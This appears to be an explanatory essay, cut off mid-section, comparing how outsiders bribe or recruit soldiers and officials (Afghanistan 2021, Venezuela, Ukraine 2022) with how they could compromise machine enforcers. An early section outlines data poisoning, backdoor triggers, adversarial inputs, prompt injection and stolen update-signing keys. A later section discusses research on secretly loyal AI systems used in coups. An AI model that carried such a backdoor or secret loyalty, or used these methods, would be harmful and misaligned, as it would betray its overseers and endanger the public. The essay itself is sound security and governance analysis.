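# How outsiders turn a state's enforcers: bribing and recruiting people compared with compromising machines

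## What it means to turn an enforcer

Governments rely on soldiers, police and guards to stay in power, and their enemies have long tried to buy, recruit or persuade those people. In recent decades, cameras, drones and software have taken over some of the work. Outsiders can turn these systems by breaking into them, feeding them false data or corrupting their code.

An *enforcer* is any person or machine that watches, arrests, guards or uses force on behalf of a ruler or government. The *principal* is the ruler, government or commander the enforcer is supposed to serve. An outsider *turns* an enforcer by getting it to stand aside, inform, or act for the outsider.

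### Why guards are a problem for the ruler they guard

A principal-agent problem arises when one party hands a task to another whose interests differ and whose conduct the first cannot fully observe. The problem is acute for rulers because their enforcers are armed. David Hume remarked in the eighteenth century that a despot might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion", a line Svolik (2012) uses as the epigraph to the chapter *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, argue that a military strong enough to repress the public may also turn on the elite that pays it, so the elite must offer high wages and policy concessions, and sometimes even these are not enough.

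*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) reduces the problem to a small model. A general gets a benefit *b* from the existing order, on a scale where 0 is death or prison and 1 is ruling himself. He can stay loyal or attempt a coup, which lowers his payoff by *c*. Afterwards an outside threat arrives, and whoever is in charge must beat it. The general's chance of beating that threat is *p*, and his chance of beating the ruler's own defences is *q*. Loyalty is worth *p* × *b* to him and a coup is worth *p* × *q* − *c*, so he rebels when *p* × (*q* − *b*) is greater than *c*.

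With *b* = 0.4, *q* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.1, the left side is 0.27 under a weak threat (*p* = 0.9), and he rebels. Under a grave threat (*p* = 0.3), it is 0.09 and he stays loyal, since there is little point in seizing power that someone else is about to take. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that grave threats alone do not make armies disloyal. The danger comes when the ruler and the army judge the threat differently, and a ruler who overestimates it gives the army more strength than is safe.

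In this model, those who threaten the state fight it but never make the general an offer. Suppose they promise him a benefit *a* for standing aside. If he believes the promise, he should accept once *a* exceeds *p* × *b*, the value of staying loyal. With the same numbers, this threshold is 0.36 when the threat is weak and only 0.12 when it is grave. So the conditions that keep a general from rebelling on his own account also reduce the benefit an outsider must promise him. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* draws a related distinction between two ways an army can be disloyal, by staging a coup or by failing to fend off an uprising.

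Accepting an outsider's offer also differs from an enforcer's everyday misconduct. A policeman who sleeps on duty or shakes down drivers cheats his principal, but he needs the principal to stay in power because he profits only while he holds the job. The outsider pays for something that may bring the principal down, and usually needs it only once, at a moment of the outsider's choosing. Everyday corruption can still endanger the ruler, however. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models a security agency that can enrich itself through "politics", which takes from the ruler's share, or through "corruption", which does not. In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive when politics is the only temptation, because opportunities for corruption distort the agency's incentive to stop threats before they grow.

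Machines are not paid wages and do not take graft, so replacing the human staff with machines eliminates the enforcer's own shirking and looting. The remaining risks are error, misuse by the principal, and compromise by outsiders.

### Three things an outsider may want

Often the outsider only wants an enforcer to stop doing its job. A guard may leave a gate unlocked and go home, much as Afghan garrisons surrendered their posts to the Taliban on a large scale in 2021. A compromised camera may freeze on an old image or miss one particular face.

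Informing requires more, because it has to continue undetected for some time. For example, a guard might pass the patrol rota to a foreign service every month, or a camera can keep working for its owner while copying the footage to someone else, as happened with Tehran's cameras.

The hardest result to get is an enforcer that acts for the outsider, such as a bodyguard who shoots the person under protection or an armed drone that attacks its own side's column. People are more reluctant to do this than to walk away, and they risk far worse punishment for it. With a machine, redirecting it may be only slightly harder than stopping it, or much harder, depending on the method used. Jamming a drone's radio can ground it but will not aim it, whereas someone who controls its command link can do both.

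Enforcers who stand aside can still decide the outcome. Tom Davidson of Forethought, an AI strategy research institute, gives rough figures in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He thinks a plotter would have enough support for a coup if a tenth of a state's military machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. The figures are his judgement and aren't based on data, but the logic is familiar from human armies, where a small force wins if the rest stay in barracks.

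### The chain behind a machine enforcer

Outsiders can approach a human guard directly. A machine's conduct depends on a chain of files, firms and people, and outsiders can compromise it through any one of them.

1. Training data. A model that recognises faces or vehicles learns from examples. *Data poisoning* means placing harmful examples among them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, define it by the attacker's control over part of the training data. The attacker need never come near the finished machine.

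2. The model. Training produces a file of numbers, and anyone with access to that file or to the training process can alter it directly. Either route can leave a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image model return whatever label the attacker chose. They add that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. For the same reason ordinary testing is unlikely to find it.

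3. The device. A camera or drone has sensors, a radio link and a computer, and an intruder can attack the last two as with any networked equipment. The sensors offer another way in. An *adversarial input* is an object, image or signal made so that a model misreads it; a well-known case is the stop sign that a vision model takes for a speed limit sign. Where the system includes a language-model agent, a program that reads text and takes actions, there is also *prompt injection*: text that the agent meets in its work and wrongly treats as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues trace this to the practice of joining untrusted text and trusted instructions in a single prompt.

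4. The update channel. Makers send new software to machines already in service. *Update signing* protects this channel. The maker computes a short digest of the new software and signs it with a secret key; each machine holds the matching public key, checks the signature, and refuses anything that fails. The check proves that the key holder approved the software. It proves nothing about whether the software is harmless, so a thief with the key, or an employee who signs what he should not, gets past every machine at once.

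5. The operator. Someone in a control room sees the alerts, flies the drone or edits the watch list. This person is an *insider*, someone whose job gives access to the systems or people that control enforcers, and all the old methods work on insiders: money, blackmail, ideology, fear.

6. The supplier. The maker often keeps a hold on equipment after the sale, through updates, spare parts, data or remote access. This is *supplier leverage*, and a foreign government may be able to use it by leaning on the maker, with no break-in at all.

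How far an attack spreads depends on which link is attacked. A bribed operator hands over whatever that one control room runs. A backdoor in the model or a malicious signed update can reach the whole *fleet*, meaning all the machines that run the same model, firmware or update channel. Adversarial inputs fall in between, since a painted pattern fools only the cameras that see it but may well work on any camera with the same model. A *shared failure* happens when one cause makes many enforcers fail together. People have shared failures too, mostly caused by beliefs. In the AXRP interview, Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. A plotter who captures the radio station and announces victory is trying to change what each soldier expects the others to do.

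### What machines do in late 2026

Machines have gone further in taking over watching than any other task. In November 2026, Dubai's police displayed an upgraded driverless patrol vehicle that recognises wanted faces and number plates and flags fights, thefts and people carrying blades. It then alerts the operations room, and officers take any further action, according to Ali's *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*. American police similarly use drones to observe a scene. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that a pilot programme in Oceanside, California, halved response times for the most urgent calls, and that the department is adding two drones. San Francisco's drones have human pilots, whom the department has centralised, according to Lawrence's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026).

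In these programmes machines find people, and officers stop, search and detain them. Officers can also decide to ignore an alert. An outsider who blinds the Dubai vehicle takes away one of the police force's ways of finding people, but the force still has its officers.

Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports growing deployment of autonomous weapons, mainly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. These drones may not all be autonomous in the sense used at the UN. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, describes the weapons under discussion there as ones that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that a soldier steers by video link does not meet that description, because the soldier still decides when to fire, and an outsider could in principle bribe that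 soldier.

Law does little to stop states from using machines as enforcers. UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 participating countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). For domestic policing, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia 2026) warns that no laws protect Americans from police who deploy armed drones and robots. This gap in the law is not evidence that police forces or armies made up mostly of machines exist. They are still a projection, as is any account of how one would be corrupted. But Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers and attackers have already demonstrated many of the attacks on single links of the chain under real-world conditions.

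### Two rival claims

The optimistic claim for a ruler is that machines cannot be bribed, so corruptibility falls as they replace people. A drone has no debts, no relatives in the crowd and no opinion about who will win. The terms *b*, *c* and *a* in the model of the general have no meaning for a drone, so it has no price at which it would sell.

The rival claim appears in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) on how a small group might seize a state. They accept much of the first claim. Human allegiance has to be earned and maintained, they write, while an AI workforce could be made unwaveringly loyal to one person. But it could also be secretly loyal to someone else, and an entire workforce could descend from "just a few compromised systems". The machines might all be copies of one secretly loyal model, or variants that developers adapted from it for different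 jobs. They might even be independent systems, if the AI systems that designed them were themselves secretly loyal. A military that inspects only the finished robot would then be checking several generations after the compromise was introduced.

Davidson and colleagues also consider ordinary hacking. If one AI project hurriedly designs most of a country's military systems, those systems may share so much software that a few flaws would let an attacker into most of them.

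The report's main suspects are insiders such as company executives, heads of state and senior officers. Foreign adversaries are a lesser possibility, though Davidson and colleagues think it likely that major powers will have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects, and that a few such people could accomplish a lot with a large hacking and research effort behind them. The report also assumes AI much more advanced than that of April 2025, deployed widely in armies and governments. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the police programmes described above fall far short of such deployment.

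Davidson and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalty" for a system that pursues its hidden master's interests reliably and flexibly. They exclude simple backdoors that change behaviour on a few rare inputs, but such a backdoor would be enough for many outsiders, such as one who only wants the cameras to fail on one night.

Replacing human guards with machines can reduce the average number an outsider turns while raising the chance that all of them are turned. Suppose ten guards hold a building and an outsider has a 50 percent chance of bribing each one, independently of the rest. On average five will take the bribe, and the chance that all ten do is one in 1,024. Now suppose ten drones from a single fleet replace the guards, and the outsider has a 5 percent chance of finding a shared flaw that lets them take over all ten. The average number turned drops from five to a half, but the chance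 of losing all ten rises to 5 percent, about fifty times what it was.

These numbers are invented, and their weakest assumption is that guards decide independently. If Singh is right about soldiers, each guard watches the others, and once enough of them expect the government to fall, the rest follow. A garrison can then turn all at once, much like a fleet of machines with a common flaw. The comparison therefore depends on how likely the members of each group are to turn together. For machines, that depends partly on how many separate models, signing keys and suppliers the government uses, so Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several providers.

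## Buying surrenders: Afghanistan in 2021

In the summer of 2021 the Afghan army and police came close to turning all at once. On 1 May, as American troops began their final withdrawal, the government held all 34 provincial capitals and all but 31 of its district centres, according to the Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Afghanistan's conflict in 2021 (2)*. Clark's *Menace, Negotiation, Attack* (2021), a study for the same research group, counts 197 more district centres that the Taliban had taken and held by mid-July. Then 33 of the 34 provinces, including Kabul, fell in ten days from 6 August, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) by SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction.

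Although the Taliban fought hard for some areas, SIGAR concludes that they gained most districts and provinces through surrenders negotiated with officials, elders and commanders, and in many cases they paid the men who surrendered. The known payments are under $200 a man. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion building the Afghan force.

### From village cease-fires to provincial capitals

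In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, committing to withdraw all its troops and contractors. The Afghan government was not a party to it. Over the following months the Taliban approached some of the government's lowest-ranking officials in rural villages. Afghan officials often called the resulting deals cease-fires, but an Afghan officer and a US official told the Press Herald, an American newspaper, that the Taliban were offering money to government forces who handed over their weapons.

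The label was believable because Afghans had made real local truces for years. *The Domino Effect in Paktia and the Fall of Zurmat* (Ruttig and Sadat, 2021) describes one that elders in the district of Lezha Mangal brokered in 2018. Each side agreed to stay out of the other's area, and the government dismantled every security post outside the district centre. Residents welcomed the end of the fighting, but the Taliban now surrounded the officials in the centre. A truce could also free Taliban fighters to attack elsewhere. On 17 May 2021, elders in Alingar, a district of Laghman province, negotiated a 30-day ceasefire. The Taliban shifted their effort to another district, where five outposts surrendered within days, and then broke the truce in Alingar.

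The talks moved up to district level and then to the provincial capitals, accelerating after President Biden announced in April 2021 that American forces would leave without conditions. In Kunduz, tribal elders mediated for days before the last government base surrendered. In Herat, after a single night of negotiation, the governor resigned and senior interior ministry and intelligence officials surrendered, along with hundreds of troops.

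### What the Taliban offered a garrison

*Taliban force growing number of Afghanistan forces to surrender* (The Irish Times, May 2021) gives the clearest description of how the Taliban obtained surrenders. Taliban fighters first cut the roads to an outpost, so food and ammunition ran low. Then members of an "Invitation and Guidance Committee", the Taliban body that handled surrenders, called the commander and sometimes his family. One district police chief in Wardak province received more than ten calls before he gave up his command centre.

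Village elders delivered the Taliban's offer in person. In Laghman, different elders negotiated with the commanders of seven outposts over ten days. They told the commanders that no reinforcements were coming and guaranteed the men's lives, but put nothing in writing. All seven outposts surrendered, and at least 120 soldiers and police walked unarmed to the government-held provincial centre. The governor of Laghman said the Taliban had handpicked many of the elders. An Afghan analyst told Ruttig and Sadat that in Paktia the Taliban offered elders money to win over the district authorities, and warned soldiers' mothers that their sons would die unless they came home.

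In several cases the committees gave each man about $130 and civilian clothes. They filmed him promising never to rejoin the security forces, recorded his phone number and the names of his relatives, and vowed to kill him if he broke the promise. These measures gave a single payment a lasting effect, because without them a man could take the money, rest for a week and return to duty. The governor of Laghman was indeed hoping to send 60 police who had surrendered back to retake their outposts.

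Other reported offers were of similar size. Bacha, a police commander in Kandahar, recalled that the Taliban had offered $150 to anyone from the government who surrendered and joined them. A former senior official told SIGAR of offers of 5,000 afghanis, roughly $65, for "travel expenses". If the committees had paid $130 to each of the 120 men in Laghman, the seven outposts would have cost them less than $16,000. That figure excludes the cost of the siege, without which few of the men would have listened to the offer.

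### What else broke the army

SIGAR does not treat bribery as the main cause. Its interim report, SIGAR's *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), calls the American decision to withdraw the "single most important factor". The final report again puts that decision first, in a list of six short-term causes:

1. the US decision to withdraw its troops and contractors;
2. the cut in American military support, above all airstrikes;
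3. the Afghan forces' failure to become self-sustaining;
4. President Ashraf Ghani's frequent changes of commanders and his preference for loyalists;
5. the lack of a national security plan;
6. the Taliban's skill in exploiting these weaknesses.

Paid surrenders belong under the sixth. Corruption appears separately, among eight longer-term causes.

The loss of American support was large and quick. US airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the Doha agreement. A former Afghan general told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawk helicopters were out of action within months of the maintenance contractors leaving in 2021. Isolated garrisons depended on aircraft for food, ammunition and the evacuation of their wounded. SIGAR relied heavily on former Afghan officials, who had reason to blame Washington and Ghani, and the US Defense Department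 disputed some of its conclusions. But local people describe the same shortages. A teacher in Jaghatu district said that the soldiers there were drinking rainwater after a week under siege, and that they resisted the final attack for only an hour and a half.

Many units did fight. Zurmat district in Paktia held out for almost two months, while 11 of the province's 14 districts fell within six days, most without much resistance. Zurmat's defenders left only when supplies and reinforcements failed to arrive and elders brokered a withdrawal. In mid-July, Clark found that government forces still held almost all their positions in the eastern provinces of Nangrahar and Kunar. Nangrahar had a capable army contingent and strong local militias, both hardened by fighting the Islamic State, and the Taliban there were relatively weak.

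The army and police had an official strength of 300,000, but the Taliban did not have to turn that many people. Officers had filled the payroll with "ghost soldiers", men who had died, deserted or never existed, and pocketed their wages. The last finance minister, Khalid Payenda, claimed that at least 80 percent of the names were ghosts. Other officials denied that the army still had a serious problem by 2021. A SIGAR audit found duplicate or invalid identity numbers in under 5 percent of about 175,000 personnel records, but that kind of check cannot detect a real man who has gone home. Local evidence suggests a bigger problem than the audit did. Zurmat, for example, should have had 100 police but had no more than 30. Because the true size of the force is unknown, nobody can say what share of it the Taliban bought.

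### Why the price fell

A small model shows how $150 could be enough. An officer chooses between staying at his post and taking a bribe *b* to switch sides. The symbols here are defined separately from those in the model of the general.

- *p* is the probability, in his own mind, that the government will fall.
- *w* is what staying is worth to him if the government survives.
- *F* is his punishment for switching if the government survives.
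- *D* is what he loses by being on the losing side if the government falls.

If he stays, he can expect (1 − *p*) × *w* − *p* × *D*. If he switches, he can expect *b* − (1 − *p*) × *F*. So he switches when

*b* > (1 − *p*)(*w* + *F*) − *pD*

and the right-hand side is his price. Take invented values, in dollars, of *w* = 200, *F* = 2,000 and *D* = 3,000:

| Belief that the government will fall (*p*) | Price |
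|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,680 |
| 0.2 | 1,160 |
| 0.3 | 640 |
| 0.4 | 120 |
| 0.5 | none (−400) |

Each percentage point that pessimism adds to *p* lowers the bribe the officer needs by $52. At *p* = 0.5 he would pay to get out. Without a bribe he leaves once *p* passes about 0.42, and an offer of $150 lowers that threshold only to about 0.39. With these numbers, a small bribe sways only people who are already close to leaving, and the outsider gains far more by influencing what they believe.

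Most of what the Taliban did can be read as pressure on one of these terms. The siege and the message that no help was coming raised *p*. The threats to kill those who held out raised *D*, and so did the amnesty, because *D* is the difference between what happens to a man who fights to the end and what happens to one who surrenders. The Taliban also tried to reduce *F*. After the police chief from Wardak got home, a committee member phoned to assure him that the government would not imprison him, because the Taliban had enough power inside it to get him released. The American departure also reduced *F*. One police officer told the Press Herald that without the United States "there was no fear of being caught for corruption".

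Missed pay lowers *w*, and police on the front line in Kandahar said they had gone six to nine months without salaries. In the example, setting *w* to zero lowers the price at *p* = 0.3 only from 640 to 500, while halving *F* eliminates it. The larger effect of *F* depends on the values chosen, and the comparison probably understates the harm of missing wages. A government that cannot pay its police for half a year also looks unlikely to last, so the arrears would have raised *p* as well.

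The soldiers' explanations mostly fit the model. A special forces officer said that some of those who first met the Taliban "just wanted the money". Others took the American withdrawal as an assurance that the Taliban would return to power, and wanted to be on the winning side. A former commander of the army's 215th Corps told SIGAR that after Doha the average soldier went into "survival mode" and became open to deals. Bacha, the police commander who remembered the $150 offer, had been retreating for more than three months when he asked a reporter, "what is the price now?" According to the model, the Taliban had less and less need to pay him anything as they closed in on Kandahar.

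The government's leaders changed their beliefs much more slowly. The first cause of the government's fall listed in *Testimony of John F. Sopko*, by SIGAR's head, Sopko (2023), is that its officials did not believe the Americans would really leave. Ghani underestimated the threat, unlike the ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model, who overestimates it. On 1 August, five days before the first provincial capital fell, he presented a plan to turn the war around within six months.

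### How one surrender led to the next

An officer cannot observe *p* directly, so he looks at what other officers do. Suppose several commanders have the values above and start at *p* = 0.3, and each surrender raises *p* by 0.06 for those who remain. The first commander's surrender costs $640, the second $328 and the third $16. From the fourth onwards, commanders surrender without payment. The total is therefore $984 whether there are four garrisons or forty, which matters when comparing this cost with that of compromising machines.

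Real chains of surrenders looked much like this. On 19 May the governor of Laghman predicted that he would regain his seven lost outposts in about a month. Hours later a nearby district centre surrendered without resistance, and by the next morning five more outposts had done the same. Defections by senior officials had effects farther away. After a high interior ministry official surrendered in Herat, a junior officer of the same ministry in Kabul told the Press Herald, "If he does that, what should I do?" Clark writes that commanders short of supplies had to decide whether they wanted their district to be the last one in the province still holding out.

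Surrenders also changed the military situation. The Taliban gained weapons and vehicles from each garrison, and the fighters who had surrounded it could move on to the next. A neighbour's departure could leave a unit exposed, whatever its commander believed about Kabul. The former official who described the 5,000-afghani offers said that the Taliban told police the Americans had already agreed to hand over the territory. The police, unpaid for months, took the money and abandoned their posts. Soldiers nearby "panicked", thinking that the police had made a deal and that the Taliban would butcher them, and they fled too, although the Taliban had not paid them.

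The surrenders were a shared failure. The Doha agreement and Biden's announcement raised *p*, the chance of surrender, for the whole force at the same time, and each surrender then raised it further for those who remained. The example of ten guards who each decide independently therefore fits Laghman and Paktia poorly.

A cascade can be stopped, at least for a while. In late June the government sent commandos and a militia, with air support, into three districts of Paktia that had fallen. They retook all three district centres within two days, but the government lost one again a day later. Some men also had reasons to fight that the formula leaves out. Muhammad Agha Bambard, a police officer in a nine-man outpost in Laghman, said he would never surrender because the Taliban had killed two of his brothers. His commander rejected every call from the Taliban, though three nearby outposts had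 given up. Four days after the two men spoke to a reporter, the Taliban overran the outpost, killed one officer and took the others prisoner.

### When the commander decides for everyone

The formula describes an officer who chooses for himself, but many Afghan soldiers could not. A special forces unit was guarding a border crossing in Kandahar when a commander told it to surrender: "Don't fire a single shot." The border police beside the unit had already surrendered, but the men wanted to fight. They expected the Taliban to kill them if they gave up, so the amnesty gave them no reason to surrender. They put down their weapons, changed into civilian clothes and fled. One said he was ashamed, but that his own government would have sold him to the Taliban if he had stayed.

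*Afghanistan's Conflict in 2021 (1)*, van Bijlert's compilation of accounts from 42 interviews across 26 provinces, also includes reports of orders to stop fighting. A resident of Faizabad said the city fell because the central government ordered the army not to fight. A former official in Ghor province said local forces had asked for air support and instead received instructions from the national security adviser to make a tactical retreat. Few of these witnesses could know what the government in Kabul had decided, and SIGAR leaves open whether some of the orders were real. A retreat to a stronger position can also be sound tactics. But a low-ranking soldier could not easily tell a tactical retreat from a bought surrender, and a rumour of either would raise his *p*.

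A deal with one commander could therefore deliver everyone under him, and the price may not have depended on how many men he had. In this respect a garrison resembles a fleet of machines with a single operator, except that the men could refuse the deal or never hear of it. In Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, some police kept shooting because nobody had told them about the surrender. The Taliban called to them through loudspeakers, "Don't fight. Your commanders have already surrendered." Some soldiers and police who had received letters of forgiveness later fired on the Taliban from their homes. The Taliban knew their addresses and arrested them, and a local health worker heard that the Taliban had killed around a hundred.

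Other soldiers obeyed their orders to the end. By the time Ghani fled on 15 August, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The seventh, the 215th in Helmand, fought for two more days, until it was ordered to stop.

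## Foreign recruitment of officers before an invasion or raid

The Taliban bargained with garrisons they had already surrounded. A foreign intelligence service usually has to make its offer months or years before any attack, while the government still looks secure and can punish a traitor. In the model of the Afghan officer, someone approached this early has a low *p* (his estimate of the chance that the government will fall), so his price is high. Most recruits in the cases below gave the outsider information or stopped doing their jobs, and few fought.

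### Sixteen months with Maduro's pilot

*US agent tried to recruit Maduro's pilot to capture Venezuelan leader* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Daily Sabah, is one of the fullest public accounts of a recruitment attempt. It describes how Edwin Lopez, an American federal agent, tried and failed to persuade the pilot of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to fly Maduro to a place where American authorities could capture him. The reporters relied on anonymous officials for much of the story, but they authenticated the text messages between Lopez and the pilot.

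Lopez found his candidate by luck. In April 2024 an informant told the US embassy in the Dominican Republic that two of Maduro's jets were in the country for repairs. When five Venezuelan pilots came to collect them, Lopez and his colleagues interviewed each one in an airport hangar, leaving Maduro's regular pilot, Bitner Villegas, until last.

*Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, describes a method that Soviet manuals recommended and Russia still prefers. The intelligence service recruits a senior official, who then builds a network of his own clients. Many of them believe they are doing favours for an official of their own country. In October 2026 the CIA instead published a message in Spanish inviting Cubans to contact it confidentially and describe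 their jobs and the sensitive data they could reach, according to *CIA Director Who Played Key Role in Maduro's Capture* (Castillo, 2026). Such an advertisement spares the recruiter from searching for candidates, but Cuban counterintelligence officers can answer it too.

In the hangar, Lopez tested Villegas by asking whether he had ever flown Maduro or the previous president, Hugo Chávez. Lopez already knew the answer. Villegas dodged the question at first, then admitted that he had. He showed the agents photographs of himself with both men and described military installations he had visited. One of Lopez's colleagues was secretly recording Villegas.

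Lopez then made an offer that combined money with an appeal to belief. He told Villegas that he would be rich and loved by millions of Venezuelans if he landed Maduro in the Dominican Republic, Puerto Rico or Guantánamo Bay. Villegas didn't commit, but he left his phone number.

Lopez and Villegas exchanged about a dozen messages on WhatsApp and Telegram. In August 2025 Lopez sent a link to the announcement that the American reward for Maduro's capture had risen to $50 million. In September Villegas wrote back, "The last thing we are is traitors." Lopez replied with a photograph of their meeting. He later named Villegas's three children and said a better future awaited them in the United States. Lopez presented this as a promise, but a father may well feel threatened when a foreign agent names his children. Villegas blocked Lopez's number.

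The $50 million was more than 300,000 times the $150 that the Taliban offered in Kandahar. But Villegas could not be sure of collecting it, and Maduro had jailed even powerful allies whom he suspected of disloyalty. The next day Marshall Billingslea, a former American security official, posted a cropped version of the photograph online as part of an effort by Lopez's side to make Maduro doubt his pilot. Venezuela's interior minister responded by praising Villegas's loyalty on television while the pilot stood beside him with a raised fist.

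Failures like this one become public partly because nobody has to protect the recruit. An intelligence service that succeeds has good reason to keep the recruitment secret, so the known cases probably make recruiting officers look harder than it is.

### Crimea in 2014 and the attempt to repeat it

Russia had much better conditions for recruiting officers when it seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine's president had just fled Kyiv. Russian troops were already on the peninsula at the Sevastopol naval base, and many of the Ukrainian servicemen in Crimea had homes and families nearby. On 2 March the head of Ukraine's navy, Denys Berezovsky, defected to Crimea's pro-Russian authorities, one day after his appointment. He later became a deputy commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Most of the Ukrainian servicemen in Crimea stayed there when their units withdrew to the mainland.

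Watling and colleagues report that 11 attack helicopters and eight transport aircraft carrying Russian special forces crossed into Ukrainian airspace that February. According to General Viktor Muzhenko, a former head of the armed forces, Ukraine's air defences did not shoot them down because the leaders of the General Staff refused to give the order. The refusal doesn't prove that Russia had recruited those leaders, since the government they answered to was only days old and opening fire could have started a war.

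In 2022 a small group of Russian planners thought they could repeat this success. The FSB, Russia's security service, apparently received orders in July 2021 to plan an occupation of Ukraine, and it expanded the section responsible from about two dozen staff to more than 200. The section worked out which agents Russia's services already had and how to use them. That autumn the agents began taking brief holidays, at short notice, in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt, where they met their handlers to receive new instructions.

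Some of the alleged agents were very senior. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, accuses Andriy Derkach, a member of parliament, of taking $3–4 million a month from Russian military intelligence to set up private security firms that would guide Russian troops into towns and help hold those towns. Prosecutors accuse an SBU general, Oleg Kulinich, of suppressing intelligence about preparations for the attack from Crimea. Kulinich also allegedly secured the appointment of Andriy Naumov, another general accused of treason, as head of the department that investigates the SBU's own officers, including any recruited by Russia.

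Watling and colleagues drew mainly on interviews with Ukrainian intelligence and law enforcement officials, who have an interest in blaming defeats on traitors. They also used captured Russian documents and checked many of their conclusions with agencies outside Ukraine.

### The first three days in Ukraine

During the first three days of the invasion, every Ukrainian general received calls or text messages, often from Russian counterparts he knew personally, urging him not to act. Almost all colonels received similar texts from unknown numbers. Russia's agents inside Ukraine avoided presenting themselves as Russian. They told local commanders that Russian forces were far stronger and that resisting would waste Ukrainian lives.

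According to Watling and colleagues, the Russians meant these appeals to paralyse the central government and isolate units in the field for long enough to occupy the main cities, not to bring about a general surrender. They expected to hold Kyiv within 72 hours. Many middle-ranking officials who were Russian agents stopped answering messages or left their posts, which cut some units off from the government. The plan was for these officials to reappear once Russian troops had arrived.

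The best-known apparent success is the Chornobyl nuclear plant, whose 169 guards surrendered in less than two hours without a fight. *How Russia spread a secret web of agents across Ukraine*, a 2022 Reuters investigation published in the Business Standard, cites a source with direct knowledge of the invasion plan who said Russia had sent agents to bribe officials there from November 2021. Reuters could not verify this.

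The plant's head of security, Valentin Viter, acknowledges phoning the guards' commander on the morning of the invasion and telling him, "Spare your people." Watling and colleagues describe this as advice to surrender. Viter's lawyer says the two men did not discuss surrender, and investigators had found nothing to connect Viter to Russia's services. He also had no authority over the guards, whose superiors point out that the laws of war restrict fighting at nuclear sites. The guards may therefore have surrendered without anyone having bribed or recruited them. The retreating Russians still took most of them away as prisoners.

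Elsewhere much of the network failed, partly because the invasion changed what the agents' work meant. Watling and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a policeman who sells information to an official in another Ukrainian department. The risk is negligible until he realises that the information may guide tanks into his city. Agents also lost their incentive to help when Russian troops missed their first objectives. Some waited for later instructions, while others broke off contact with their handlers.

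Where Russian troops took control, mostly in the south, they found enough collaborators to run an occupation. Watling and colleagues think the same would probably have happened in other cities if the army had reached them. In the terms of the Afghan model, the networks depended on a high *p*, which only the Russian army could provide. Berezovsky changed sides when Kyiv's authority in Crimea was collapsing, whereas the officials Russia called on in February 2022 had a president who stayed in the capital and an army that was fighting back.

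### Why a bribed officer may not deliver

An outsider who hires someone else's enforcer has a principal-agent problem too. The agent has already shown that he will deceive an employer, and the outsider can't take him to court. The agent keeps any advance payment whatever he does, so it has no direct effect on his choice when he must act.

The example of the Afghan officer, who leaves without a bribe once *p* passes about 0.42, shows how much this matters. With the same invented values, three ways of offering him $1,000 have quite different effects:

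| When he gets the $1,000 | He acts once *p* passes |
|---|---|
| Months in advance | 0.42 |
| At the moment he acts | 0.23 |
| After the outsider wins | 0.35 |

The last figure is higher than the second because he will collect only if the government falls. Even if he trusts the outsider completely, he values the promise at *p* × 1,000. The Taliban could pay a man as he handed over his rifle, but a foreign service preparing an invasion usually has to rely on advances and promises. It can also threaten to expose what the agent has already done, as Lopez's photograph implied, but it loses the agent if it carries out the threat.

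The agent also has a reason to wait. After doing nothing for a day, he can come forward and claim to have helped if the invaders are winning, or go back to work if they are losing. Russia's plan made this easy because many agents only had to disappear until the troops arrived. If an agent went silent on 24 February, his handler could not tell whether he was following instructions or had deserted.

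Agents also exaggerate. A person close to the separatist leadership in eastern Ukraine told Reuters that the Kremlin had relied on "clowns" who told it what it wanted to hear "because otherwise they won't get paid", according to The Business Standard. Former Ukrainian officials living in Moscow also had a motive to encourage an invasion, because it might have returned them to power. Some senior Russian intelligence officers recommended a delay until the summer of 2022 because the political unrest that the plan required had not happened, but Moscow went ahead. Watling and colleagues infer that Russia's leadership had told its intelligence services to prepare an occupation by a deadline, not to judge whether one would work.

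Recruited officers can keep the money and then change their minds, or exaggerate their influence to get more pay. A backdoor in a machine avoids these problems, but it may still fail if the owner has replaced the software before the attack.

Among human recruits, informers are the easiest to hold to a deal. The buyer can pay for each report and check it against other sources before anyone's life depends on it. Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers to independently confirm a target's location, according to The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). An officer who has promised to open a gate during an attack can't prove his reliability in this way beforehand.

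### The source close to Maduro

American special forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, just over three months after Villegas blocked Lopez's number. Several news organisations reported that a Venezuelan had helped the Americans, but officials who spoke publicly credited other things.

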